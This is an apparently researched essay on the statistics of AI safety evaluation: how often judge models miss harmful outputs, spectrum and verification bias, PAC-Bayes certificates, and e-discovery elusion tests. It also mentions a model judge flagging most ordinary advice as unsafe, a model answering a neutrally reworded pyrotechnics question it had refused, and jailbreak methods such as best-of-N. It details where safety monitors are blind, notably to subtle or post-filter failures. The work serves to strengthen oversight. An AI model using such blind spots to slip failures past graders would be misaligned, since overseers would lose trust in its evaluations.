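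Sometimes the reference is another automated judge. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) used Llama Guard and a DeepSeek-based judge to grade the same 400 answers. The judges agreed on 361 (90%), but Llama Guard flagged 62 answers as failures and the DeepSeek judge flagged 49, with 36 in common. The DeepSeek judge missed 26 of 62 failures (42%) if Llama Guard is the reference, and Llama Guard missed 13 of 49 (27%) if the DeepSeek judge is. Both figures may be far from the true miss rates, since nobody in this comparison checked the answers the judges disagreed about.

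Some apparent misses are disagreements about what counts as unsafe. Yang and colleagues count a faithful translation of a harmful statement as unsafe unless the answer adds a warning or a rebuttal. One of their queries asks for a Chinese translation of a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and says that discussing its dangers only creates panic. YuFeng-XGuard labeled the translation safe, which counts as a miss. A tester whose policy allows plain translation would consider the same label correct. The 36% miss rate therefore includes some answers on which the grader may have applied a different policy, and we can't tell how many from the overall figure.

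Reviewers also miss failures that they would recognise if someone pointed them out. The effect on the measured sensitivity depends on which ones they miss. Suppose a batch contains 100 failures, of which the grader flags 60. A human reviewer, whose labels serve as the reference, finds 70 and never calls a harmless output a failure. The true sensitivity is 60%, but the measured one can be quite different:

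| Failures the reviewer overlooks | Found, among the 60 flagged | Found, among the 40 unflagged | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the grader's misses | 42 | 28 | 60% |
| All among the grader's misses | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| All among the grader's catches | 30 | 40 | 43% |

In the middle row, the reviewer and the grader both overlook the same 30 failures. Those 30 are not counted as failures, so a grader that misses 40% of failures seems to miss only 14%. For 10,000 unflagged outputs, the bound would be 0.035% when it should be 0.050%. If the reviewer overlooked exactly the 40 failures that the grader did, the measured sensitivity would be 100%.

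Overlap of this kind is plausible because subtle failures are hard for both people and machines to spot, and it is even more likely when language models write the reference labels. Wu and colleagues took the majority vote of three language models and asked people to label only the cases where none of the models in the majority could quote a supporting passage word for word. Yang and colleagues also started from three models' verdicts, and three experts then checked 20% of the cases on which the models agreed and a larger share of the others. When all three models wrongly call an answer safe, there is an 80% chance that no expert checks it, and a guard model that makes the same mistake is then scored as correct. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives evidence that judges share mistakes, since its four judges were nearly unanimous on some kinds of harmful request and still disagreed with the human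 labels.

Yang and colleagues excluded 465 answers as disputed when calculating miss rates. This is reasonable when the policy does not settle the case, but a judge's score then does not reflect its performance on the answers that people find hardest.

A reviewer's false alarms bias the result in the other direction, and the bias can be large when failures are rare. Suppose the reviewer in the example of 30,000 careful readings and 30 natural failures wrongly labels one harmless output in 1,000 as a failure. The reference set will then contain about 30 outputs that are not failures, and a grader that flags all the real failures and nothing else will seem to miss half. A second expert can correct this by re-reading only the 60 or so outputs labelled as failures. Planting avoids both kinds of reviewer error, because the planter knows which outputs are failures before anyone reads them.

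### PAC-Bayes guarantees for judges

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) use PAC-Bayes theory to bound a safety judge's error on new examples, based on its error on a labelled sample and a penalty for complexity. They train a small adjustment to an existing guard model on labelled prompts and answers, then compress the adjustment. The penalty grows with the compressed adjustment's size in bits and shrinks as the labelled sample grows. The smallest adjustment they describe for an 8-billion-parameter guard takes only 80 bits. Because the bound accounts for the training, they can use the same labels to train the judge and to certify it.

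The certificate gives a 95%-confidence upper bound on the judge's overall error rate, the share of all answers it classifies wrongly. A second version bounds the Brier score, the average squared gap between the judge's stated probability and the correct label. On BeaverTails, a benchmark with about 300,000 labelled answers, the certified error rate was between 17% and 23% for the five guard models.

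An overall error rate combines misses and false flags. It equals p·(1 − s) + (1 − p)·f, where p is the share of answers that are failures, s is the share of failures the grader catches, and f is the share of non-failures it wrongly flags. A certified error rate E therefore implies only that the miss rate is at most E/p. If half of the answers are failures, a certified error rate of 17% limits the miss rate to 34%. If one answer in 1,000 is a failure, the same certified rate puts no limit on the miss rate.

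Reducing E far enough takes very large samples. For their smallest benchmark, with 792 answers, the formula gives a certificate of about 8% even if the judge makes no errors on the sample and its adjustment takes only 80 bits. That certificate would limit the miss rate only if more than 8% of the answers were failures.

The guarantee also applies only to new answers from the same source as the labelled ones. Lamb and colleagues require the answering model, its settings, its system prompt and the distribution of user prompts to stay fixed. For a new model version, a developer would have to collect new labels and recompute the certificate. The labels must also be correct, since the method treats them as the truth.

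Testers could apply the same method to failures alone to certify a miss rate, but they would again need many failures. If a judge with an 80-bit adjustment flagged all 30 of 30 failures, the certified upper limit on its miss rate would still be 90%, mostly because of the penalty for having trained on the same examples. If the developer had kept those 30 failures out of training, the ordinary 95% upper limit would be 9.5%. To certify a miss rate below 10% without keeping any failures out of training, testers would need about 660 failures, all flagged by the judge. If one case in 1,000 is a failure, finding that many would take about 660,000 careful readings.

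## Sensitivity measured on obvious harms

The safety judge WildGuard missed 2% of the failures in one labelled set and 77% in another, at least partly because the failures in the second set are harder to recognise. Such differences in difficulty can cause what medical researchers call spectrum bias, the error that comes from measuring a test's sensitivity on patients whose disease is easier or harder to detect than in the people who later take the test.

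### Where the term comes from

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed that a clinical study can misrepresent how a test will perform in practice if the study includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Later writers coined the term "spectrum bias" from their discussion of the patient spectrum.

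A dipstick test for urinary tract infections shows how large the difference can be. In *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992), clinicians at an emergency department and walk-in clinic examined 366 adults and estimated each one's chance of infection before seeing any test results. Laboratory cultures then showed who was infected. Among the 107 patients the clinicians had judged more likely than not to be infected, the dipstick detected 92% of infections (95% interval 82% to 98%). Among the other 259, it detected 56% (3% to 79%). The second interval is wide, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the two intervals do not overlap.

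The usual cause is that disease is a matter of degree. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe an underlying trait, such as blood sugar, and doctors diagnose disease when it exceeds a threshold. Every test measures the trait with some error, which changes the result mainly for people near the threshold. In their simulations, when 20% of people have the disease, a test detects 98% of cases if the ill and the healthy form two well-separated groups, and 85% if everyone lies on a single bell-shaped curve. The harmfulness of a model's outputs is also a matter of degree, and a calibration set of full compliance and flat refusals resembles the well-separated groups.

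Some writers distinguish variation in a test's accuracy from bias. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, a paper on cervical cancer screening, uses "spectrum effect" for real differences in accuracy between groups of patients. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, a paper on testing for a stomach bacterium, attributes such differences partly to flawed study designs and partly to true variation between populations. A grader that catches weapons instructions more often than bad medical advice shows a spectrum effect. Testers introduce spectrum bias when they measure the grader's sensitivity on weapons instructions and apply the figure to a model that gives bad medical advice.

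### The sensitivity that the bound needs

Sort the possible failures into types. Let type i make up a share pᵢ of all outputs, and let the grader catch a share sᵢ of that type. The pᵢ add up to the true failure rate p. If the grader raises no false flags, the chance that it flags any one output is

Σ pᵢ·sᵢ = p·Σ wᵢ·sᵢ, where wᵢ = pᵢ/p.

The weight wᵢ is the share of the model's failures that belong to type i, so the grader's average sensitivity over the failures this model produces is s̄ = Σ wᵢ·sᵢ. If the outputs are independent draws, the chance that all n go unflagged is (1 − s̄·p)^n. The separate sensitivities affect this chance only through s̄, which is weighted by the mix of failures in the tested model's outputs, not the mix in the calibration set.

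Suppose a grader catches 95% of blatant failures and 30% of subtle ones. On a calibration set that is 90% blatant, its measured sensitivity is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885.

If 80% of the tested model's failures are subtle, the sensitivity that matters is

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.43.

For 10,000 unflagged outputs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.034% with the first figure and 0.070% with the second. If the second figure is correct, a model that fails in exactly 0.034% of outputs has a 23% chance of getting through the test without a flag, while testers using the first figure would put that chance at 5%.

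A larger calibration set with the same mix does not correct the error. With 1,000 known failures, the 95% interval for the measured sensitivity would run from about 0.86 to 0.90, so the testers would be more confident in a figure that is still twice the correct one.

The average sensitivity is enough to calculate the bound only when the mix of blatant and subtle failures is fixed and the draws are independent. Suppose testers think a model's failures are equally likely to be all blatant or all subtle. The average sensitivity of 0.625 gives a bound of 0.048%. But a clean record is much more likely if all the failures are subtle, and averaging the chance of a clean record over both cases gives a bound of 0.077%.

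### A poor grader, rarer failures and a different mix

Low sensitivity alone is not spectrum bias. A grader that catches 43% of every type of failure is poor, but any calibration set will reveal this, and the bound will be correct. A lower failure rate is not spectrum bias either. If a model's failures become ten times rarer but keep the same mix, the elusion rate falls and false flags make up more of the count, but sensitivity stays the same.

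| | Measured sensitivity | Sensitivity in the test | Reported bound | Correct bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader catches 43% of every type | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.070% | 0.070% |
| Failures ten times rarer, same mix as calibration set | 0.885 | 0.885 | 0.034% | 0.034% |
| Calibration set 90% blatant, real failures 80% subtle | 0.885 | 0.43 | 0.034% | 0.070% |

In practice, the rate and the mix often change together. When Usher-Smith and colleagues lowered the prevalence in their simulations by moving the whole bell curve down, sensitivity fell because a larger share of the remaining cases lay just above the threshold. Something similar can happen when a developer trains a model to be safer.

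Testers can also make the opposite error by calibrating on unusually difficult failures. They will then underestimate the sensitivity and report an upper bound on the failure rate that is too high. This is a much safer mistake when the count is zero, but using the same sensitivity estimate to correct a count of 40 confirmed flags would exaggerate the failure rate.

### How safety training changes the mix

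Suppose the same grader checks a model that produces 100 blatant and 50 subtle failures in 10,000 outputs. Safety training then removes nearly all the blatant failures but few of the subtle ones.

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant failures | 100 | 5 | −95% |
| Subtle failures | 50 | 45 | −10% |
| All failures | 150 | 50 | −67% |
| Expected flags | 110 | 18 | −83% |
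| Grader's sensitivity | 73% | 37% | |

The training made the model safer, but flags fell by 83% and failures by only 67%. A developer who correctly measured a sensitivity of 73% before training and reused it afterwards would estimate 25 remaining failures when there are 50. In a worse case, the training might turn 95 of the blatant failures into subtle ones. Flags would then fall by 56%, to 48, but there would still be 150 failures.

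There is some evidence that training works unevenly in this way. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. During reinforcement learning, an answer's reward is its helpfulness multiplied by a safety score, which is 1 if the answer follows the policy, 0 for a severe violation and in between for a borderline one. An answer with helpfulness 0.9 and a safety score of 0.7 earns 0.63, more than a fully compliant answer with helpfulness 0.5, so training pushes hardest against clear violations. Yuan and colleagues report that the failures left after this training were less severe than those left after training a model simply to refuse.

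That is an improvement for users, but a judge may find a borderline failure harder to recognise. A subtle failure can also be severe, such as a single precise figure in an otherwise ordinary technical answer.

Refusal training can also leave failures that follow innocent-looking prompts, where a judge that relies on the prompt's wording has the least evidence of harm. In an example from the same paper, OpenAI's earlier model o3 refused a suspiciously worded question about igniting pyrotechnics but fully answered a neutrally worded one that asked for the same information.

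Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found a related pattern in monitors that screen requests before a model answers them. Every monitor he tested caught requests the model would have refused 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as requests it would have answered. Benchmarks usually report recall over both kinds together, although catching a request adds nothing if the model would have refused it. These factors do not carry over to graders of outputs, but both errors arise because the benchmark's mix differs from the mix that reaches the user.

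### When the grader is also the filter

Developers can also use a grader to block harmful outputs. If they then test what gets through with the same grader, the failure count will be zero, provided the grader gives the same verdict on the same output each time. In the example after training, the grader flags about 18 of the 50 failures, and the filter removes them. The other 32 remain among 9,982 outputs, a failure rate of 0.32%. From a count of zero, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.030%, less than a tenth of the true rate.

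Dividing by the grader's sensitivity on the calibration set cannot correct this, because its sensitivity on the remaining failures is zero. The same problem arises if the system keeps generating answers until one passes the grader. A language-model judge whose verdicts vary might flag a few of the remaining outputs on a second run, but those flags would mostly reflect its inconsistency.

A milder version occurs when the grader helps to train the model. In the method that Yuan and colleagues describe, a judge model removes the example answers it classifies as unsafe before training, so any unsafe examples that remain are ones the judge missed. Training on a grader's verdicts makes a model less likely to produce the failures that the grader recognises, so the remaining failures will tend to be ones the grader misses. The model can still produce some failures that the grader recognises, so the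 observed count need not be zero.

Testing with a different grader is better, but the estimate of its sensitivity also has to apply to the failures that passed the filter. In the example, more than 99% of these failures are subtle. A second grader that also catches 95% of blatant and 30% of subtle failures, with errors unrelated to the first grader's within each type, would catch 30.5% of them. The bound after zero flags would then be 0.098%, or higher if the two graders missed the same subtle failures.

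### Judges tested on attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides evidence that judges perform differently on the outputs that safety tests produce. In this study, people labelled 6,642 answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged. The study used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and four open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. The researchers sent the requests unmodified and with four attack methods. The labellers scored each answer from 1 (an explained refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or more as harmful. An answer that tried to comply counted as harmful even if its instructions would not have worked.

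The paper gives three reasons why a judge's validation results may not carry over. Attacks can produce distorted text unlike the harmful answers the judge was trained on (attack shift), other models write in other styles (model shift), and some subjects are harder to judge than others (data shift). The paper then tests four other judges on 2,746 of the answers. Half of the answers were harmful for every combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On answers to the unmodified requests, the HarmBench judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for the larger Gemma model. Changing a judge's threshold did not help. On Llama's answers, JailJudge scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

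Accuracy was near chance on this sample, but the sample contains only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged. It leaves out the plain refusals that make up most of a real test, so the result is weak evidence of how often a judge errs over a whole test.

The researchers also built an easier benchmark from the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, which raised average accuracy from under 60% to 70%. This makes comparisons between attacks more reliable, but a developer who used the benchmark to estimate a judge's sensitivity would be measuring it on failures chosen for being easy to judge, the narrow range that Ransohoff and Feinstein warned about. The paper also provides a second set of 971 difficult answers for finding where judges fail.

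False flags greatly affected the reported success rates of attacks. The best-of-N attack sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request, which gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless answer. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of any attack. The researchers then corrected each attack's rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful. After this correction, best-of-N had the lowest rate.

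This correction treats every broken prompt as if it had only one flagged answer. People confirmed 22% of the flags across the whole data set. At that precision, if errors were independent, ten flagged answers to one prompt would include at least one harmful answer 91% of the time. The correction can therefore be too large for prompts with many flags. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each prompt.

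Correcting for precision also doesn't account for failures the judge missed. With one answer per prompt, multiplying the flag rate by precision gives s·p, the share of answers that are failures the judge caught. Suppose this correction gives success rates of 20% and 15% for two attacks, and the judge catches 90% of the failures from the first and 50% from the second. The true rates are then about 22% and 30%, so the order reverses again.

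### Where judges disagree

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, compared six language-model judges on two kinds of risk. The first was advice in regulated fields, such as finance, and automated decisions about people. The second was overt harm, including violence, self-harm and crime. GPT-4o-mini answered 300 English queries of the first kind and 56 of the second, and each judge assessed whether each answer was safe.

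Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on the same scale as Cohen's kappa, was 0.60 for overt harm, and the judges' verdicts matched in 92% of cases. For advice and decisions, alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance, and the verdicts matched in 74% of cases. Most of the difference seems to come from Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it.

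The study has no reference labels, so its disagreement rates don't show whether Haiku raised many false flags or the other five judges missed many failures. When two judges disagree, at least one is wrong, so an average disagreement rate of 26% between pairs of judges means that the six judges' average error rate is at least 13%. For overt harm, the same calculation gives at least 4%. Both figures combine misses and false flags, which the study's data can't separate.

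Agreement doesn't prove sensitivity either. GPT-4o-mini, judging its own answers, gave the same safety verdict, presumably "safe", on all the advice in all six languages in the study. Its verdicts would have been just as consistent if half the answers had been failures.

The higher agreement on the violent queries may partly reflect how easy the answers were to judge. GPT-4o-mini mostly refused these queries or answered with standard disclaimers, which any judge can easily recognise as safe. The result does not show that judges would agree on subtle failures about violence.

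Vishnubhotla and colleagues read individual verdicts and found Gemini 2.5 Flash better at recognising appropriate content than at noticing what an answer had left out. Some answers predicted a credit score or a hiring decision in one flat sentence without a warning, and the model often failed to note that the warning was missing. In one case it called the English answer safe but its Hindi translation unsafe for lack of a warning. A calibration set of explicitly harmful text would contain few failures of omission.

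### Whether false flags make up for misses

Judges vary widely in how often they flag safe content as harmful, so the common argument that their caution inflates failure counts doesn't apply equally to all of them. Some evidence supports that argument. Lin and colleagues found 43 false flags and 3 misses in their check of 500 answers, and most of the flags in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were false. But *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models as judges of conversations with companion chatbots, and while one labelled 417 of 465 safe conversations as harmful, another wrongly flagged only 3%.

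In the same benchmark, 16 of the 20 judges had a precision below 80% on the no-harm category. By the usual definition of precision, this means that more than a fifth of the conversations these judges called harmless were harmful, which is a high elusion rate. The paper instead takes the low precision as a sign of over-flagging, but a judge can flag too many harmless conversations and still pass many harmful ones.

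False flags can offset missed failures in a total. In the example above, a false-flag rate of 0.5% would produce about 68 flags for the 50 failures that remain after safety training. Flags would have fallen by 57% since before training, which understates the improvement. At a false-flag rate of 0.1%, there would be about 28 flags, and the 76% fall would overstate the improvement. The total may therefore overcount or undercount failures, depending on a false-flag rate that few testers know to a tenth of a percentage point.

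A judge can get the total number of harmful outputs nearly right while misclassifying many individual ones. *DART* (2026) compared a judge with the consensus of two people on 200 cases of possible "harm drift" in a model's written reasoning. The judge flagged 97 cases and the people flagged 102. But the judge missed 20 of the 102, typically because the harm was implicit, and 15 of its flags were false, often on reasoning that mentioned a demographic group without making any harm worse. A developer who used the judge's flags to decide what to fix would have overlooked about a fifth of the problems.

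Lin and colleagues argue that their judge's false flags make their defence look weaker than it is. This is plausible, because all 43 false flags were on refusals and a defended model refuses more often. The argument would fail if the defence also made the remaining failures subtler, and the judge's three misses are too few to show whether it did.

When the count is zero, or reviewers have removed the false flags, the count contains no false flags to offset the missed failures. A judge's over-flagging elsewhere therefore does not lower the bound.

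### Measuring sensitivity by type of failure

Testers can start by reporting a grader's sensitivity separately for each category or severity level. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend this for medical tests, along with describing how severe the disease was in the patients studied, so that readers can judge whether the result applies to their own patients. These estimates are imprecise when there are few known failures. Thirty failures spread evenly over ten categories leave three in each, and a grader that catches all three may still have a sensitivity as low as 0.29, the lower end of the 95% interval.

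The categories also have to reflect what makes a failure hard to detect. *Rapid, point-of-care antigen tests for diagnosis of SARS-CoV-2 infection* (2025), a review of tests on people without symptoms, found an average sensitivity of 55%, but only 41% to 42% in three of the four screening settings. The average for everyone without symptoms hid this variation, and an average for a broad category such as "privacy" or "self-harm" may do the same for a safety grader. Testers should also label failures as subtle before they see the grader's verdicts, because if "subtle" means "missed by the grader", the grader's sensitivity to subtle failures is zero by definition.

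With a sensitivity for each type, testers can reweight them to match the tested model's mix. If the count is above zero, they can also use the flags to estimate how many failures of each type occurred. After the safety training, reviewers would confirm about 5 blatant and 13 or 14 subtle failures among the flags. Dividing each number by the sensitivity for its type gives 5 and 45, which add up to the true total of 50. The subtle figure is uncertain by about 12 either way from chance alone, and by more if the 0.30 sensitivity is itself an estimate.

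A count of zero gives no information about the mix of failures, so the weights have to come from elsewhere. They can come from the failures of an earlier version of the model, but in the example those give a sensitivity of 73% and a bound of 0.041%, while the trained model's mix gives 37% and 0.082%. User reports are another source, but they mostly cover the failures that users notice.

Reweighting can also greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose a calibration set has 27 blatant and 3 subtle failures, and the target mix is 80% subtle. Each subtle failure must then count 36 times as much as a blatant one, and the standard formula gives an effective sample size of about five, down from 30.

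Testers who do not know the mix of types can use the lowest sensitivity of any type, because the average sensitivity cannot be lower than that. In the example, the lowest sensitivity is 0.30, which gives a bound of 0.10%. This bound holds for every mix of the two types, including one that changes between tests, but it is higher than necessary when the hardest type is uncommon.

Chance lowers this floor further. Suppose a grader catches 90% of failures in each of ten categories, and testers have 30 known failures per category. In the category with the lowest catch rate, it will typically catch about 24 of the 30 by bad luck. The lower limit for that category is 0.61, which gives a split-error bound of 0.060%, compared with 0.043% if the testers pool all 300 failures. The testers do not need to correct for having picked the lowest of ten limits, because the limit for the truly hardest category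 is valid at its stated confidence, and choosing the lowest can only make the result more cautious.

The floor applies only to the types of failure on the list. A new type, perhaps one produced by the training, may be harder to detect than any of them. Usher-Smith and colleagues say researchers should ideally evaluate a test on data from the population in which they intend to use it. For a safety test with no flags, that means failures from the tested model itself, and any that occurred in the test are among the outputs the grader didn't flag.

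## Checking the outputs that were not flagged

Testers can also look for missed failures in the test itself by having experts read some of the outputs that the grader did not flag. Any failures they find come from the model and prompts being tested, so the mix of failures is correct. But because such failures are rare, experts have to read a great many outputs to learn much about them.

### Verification bias

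Testers who read only the flagged outputs cannot measure the grader's sensitivity. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, gives the example of prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood level of prostate-specific antigen is above a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer.

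In the invented test with 200 failures among 10,000 outputs, the grader flagged 160 failures and 49 harmless outputs. Reviewers who read only these 209 outputs could conclude only that the grader's sensitivity lies between 1.6%, if the other 9,791 outputs are all failures, and 100%, if none are. The grader would seem to have a sensitivity of 100% because every failure the reviewers knew of would be one it had flagged.

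Suppose the reviewers also read 500 of the unflagged outputs, chosen at random, and find 2 failures. If they count only the outputs they have read, the grader appears to have caught 160 of 162 failures (99%) and left 498 of 547 harmless outputs unflagged (91%). These estimates differ from the true figures of 80% and 99.5% because the reviewers read every flagged output but only about 5% of the others. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same two errors in medical imaging, where sensitivity comes out too high and specificity too low if only patients with a positive result get the reference test.

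Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that it uses the disease rates among verified patients to estimate how many unverified patients have the disease. By the same method, two failures in 500 unflagged outputs imply about 39 in all 9,791, so the grader caught 160 of about 199 failures, or 80%.

Checking unflagged outputs to estimate missed failures works only if the choice of outputs to read depends solely on the grader's verdict. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that the rates among verified patients are biased if doctors also use other information to decide whom to refer for verification. Reviewers who choose suspicious-looking unflagged outputs would likewise find too many failures and overestimate the number missed.

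The correction here also depends on only two outputs. In 12% of random samples of 500, the reviewers would find no missed failures and again estimate the sensitivity at 100%. In 15% of samples, they would find four or more and estimate the sensitivity at 67% or less. The simulation study found the correction inadequate when there are few false negatives, as is usual in safety testing.

### Recall without a search for misses

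Testers can also calculate a recall from records that contain no information about it. Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Four Ledgers, Not One Score*, examined a private Japanese project that generated synthetic care reports with matching written notes and planted 69 errors in 47 notes. Reviewers went through 22 of the notes, confirmed 22 planted errors, rejected 9 and added 79 errors of their own. From these counts, the project's scoring code would calculate a precision of 22/31 (0.710) and a recall of 22/101 (0.218).

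Both figures would be the same however well a judge performed, because the software stored the planted errors under a name meant for a judge's findings, and the project kept no record of what any judge had found in those notes.

Even if the list had come from a judge, 22/101 would be its recall only if the 79 additions were all the errors it missed. Chang and Zhu require a documented search for missed errors before anyone reports a recall. Reviewers who add whatever else they notice to a list may overlook many errors, which would make the calculated recall too high. Some of the additions may also be mistaken, since two reviewers checked only 3 of the 22 notes.

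The scoring code returns a recall of 1.0 when there are no known errors. A safety test with no flags and no audit also has no known failures, so similar code would return 1.0, as if the grader had caught every failure. Chang and Zhu recommend reporting recall as not available in such cases, along with the counts behind it. They studied a single project and don't estimate how common these mistakes are.

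### Double sampling step by step

A proper search for misses uses double sampling, which applies a cheap method to everything and an accurate one to a random part. Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, credit the main formulas to a 1970 paper by Tenenbein. For a safety test, the procedure is:

1. The grader grades all N outputs and leaves U of them unflagged.
2. Experts read every flagged output and confirm C failures.
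3. Testers draw a random sample of m unflagged outputs, and experts read those too. If they find x failures, the estimated elusion rate is x/m.
4. The estimated number of missed failures is U·x/m. Adding C gives the estimated total, and dividing by N gives the failure rate.

With 160 confirmed flags and 2 failures in an audit of 500 unflagged outputs, the estimated total is 199 failures, or 2.0% of outputs. The 95% interval for the elusion rate is 0.05% to 1.4%, or 5 to 141 missed failures, so the grader's sensitivity is between 53% and 97%.

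Suppose now that the grader flags none of the 10,000 outputs, and experts audit 300 of them and find no failures. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the elusion rate is 3/300, or 1%. Up to about 100 of the 10,000 outputs may therefore be failures.

### Why the audit gives a weaker bound

The 1% bound is about 33 times the 0.030% bound for a perfect grader, because the test has about 33 times as many outputs as the audit (10,000 versus 300). When the grader flags nothing, the audit is a random sample of 300 outputs from the whole test, so the grader's verdicts do not affect the result.

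The formula for an imperfect grader gives the same answer. An audit of 300 of the 10,000 outputs has a 3% chance of including any particular failure, so it works like a grader with a sensitivity of 0.03, and 3/(10,000 × 0.03) is 1%. This sensitivity is low, but the testers know it exactly because they chose the sample size. The bound based on the grader's own sensitivity uses all 10,000 verdicts. For a sensitivity of 0.8 it is 0.037%, but only if the grader is as sensitive to this model's failures as it was to the failures used to measure it.

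A small audit cannot confirm that it does. Suppose the grader's sensitivity on this model's failures is really 0.4 and the failure rate is 0.07%, about twice the reported bound. An audit of 300 outputs would find no failures 81% of the time.

The audit is much more useful against the possibility that the grader is blind to the model's failures. On unflagged outputs alone, a 5% chance of this rules out a useful 95% bound. If testers also audit 300 outputs, a blind grader no longer guarantees a clean record. Assuming that a grader that isn't blind catches everything, the chance of no flags and a clean audit is

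0.05 × (1 − p)^300 + 0.95 × (1 − p)^10,000,

which falls to 5% at a failure rate of 0.049%. If the chance of blindness is 10%, the upper bound is 0.23%. An audit of 300 outputs therefore lets testers report a bound in cases where they otherwise could not.

### An elusion test in court

Lawyers use an elusion test to estimate how many relevant documents they failed to hand over to the other side. They read a random sample of the null set, which is all the documents that their keyword or software search did not find or that reviewers judged irrelevant.

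Favro (2023) ruled on such a test as a court-appointed special master in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a patent case in Illinois. Deal Genius had rerun four search queries on its emails and produced 54 documents. It read 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its null set and found 2 that were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%.

Samples of about 2,400 are common in this field because they can estimate any proportion to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, warn that a margin of two points is enormous when the proportion is low. Here, the 95% interval for the elusion rate is 0.010% to 0.30%, which corresponds to between about 60 and 1,780 missed documents in the null set, with a best estimate of about 490.

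O2COOL then asked for one more search, for documents that mentioned "neck", "fan" and either of two surnames. It returned 28 documents, all of them relevant and none of them in the sample. Favro thought this raised questions about the reliability of the elusion test and wrote that the 0.08% rate may be "misleading". But the sample included only one in every 246 documents from the null set, so there was an 89% chance that it would include none of the 28. Finding 28 missed documents is also consistent with the test, which had suggested that there were at least 60.

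Favro's other objection was stronger. Deal Genius had exported the entire mailboxes of two people, although the court had ordered a review of only about four years of email. Irrelevant emails enlarge the null set and lower the elusion rate without reducing the number of missed documents. If 400,000 of the emails were outside the agreed period, removing them would raise the estimated rate from 0.08% to 0.26%, but the estimated number of missed documents would still be about 490. A safety tester could lower the elusion rate in the same way by adding thousands of everyday prompts to a test of risky ones.

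Favro ordered Deal Genius to review the 50 documents found by a further search. Targeted searches like this one find missed items much faster than random sampling. Grossman and Cormack recommend them when relevant documents are rare and lawyers can anticipate what the difficult ones look like, but the results don't show how many missed documents remain.

### The elusion fallacy

Whether 490 missed documents is a lot depends on how many the searches found. If they found only the 54 documents from the rerun queries, recall would be about 10%. But Favro also mentions well over 2,000 documents that Deal Genius had produced after he found its earlier searches incomplete. If the searches found 2,000 and missed 490, recall would be about 80%. The elusion rate is 0.08% in both cases.

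Grossman and Cormack illustrate the fallacy with a review that marks every document irrelevant and still has a low elusion rate. Likewise, at a failure rate of 0.1%, a grader that flags nothing has an elusion rate of 0.1%, and an audit of 300 outputs would find no failures 74% of the time. Finding none would let testers correctly report an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, but it would not show that the grader works.

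To avoid the fallacy, testers can first decide how much recall they need. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* converts a target recall into a limit on the elusion rate. If lawyers have found 4,000 relevant documents and want a recall of at least 75%, they can have missed at most 1,333. With 100,000 unreviewed documents, the elusion rate can be at most 1.33%, and the sample has to be large enough to show this.

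For the safety test with 160 confirmed flags, a target sensitivity of 75% allows 53 missed failures among the 9,791 unflagged outputs, or 0.54%. Auditing about 550 unflagged outputs and finding no failures would be enough to show that the grader meets this target. But this grader, whose true sensitivity is 80%, would pass the audit only about 10% of the time, because a sample of that size usually includes at least one of the 40 failures it missed. If the grader flagged nothing, any target sensitivity would allow no missed failures, so an audit could limit the failure rate but could not show that the grader has any particular sensitivity.

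### The cost of certifying recall

*Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* (Dimm, 2017) compares several ways to show that recall is high enough. The direct method is to read random documents from the whole collection until about 400 relevant ones turn up, then count how many of those the search had found. This measures recall to within five percentage points, but it requires reading about 400/p documents if a share p of the collection is relevant.

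The alternative that requires the smallest sample is to accept the search if a sample from the null set contains no relevant documents. The elusion rate equals p·(1 − s) divided by the share of documents in the null set, which is close to 1 when few documents are relevant. To show with a 2.5% risk of error that recall is at least 70%, lawyers have to rule out an elusion rate of 0.3·p, which takes a sample of about 3.7/(0.3·p) ≈ 12/p documents. But Dimm finds that a search is more likely to fail this test than pass it unless its recall is above 94%. Lawyers can't simply repeat a failed test until the search passes, because each repetition adds to the chance of accepting a poor search.

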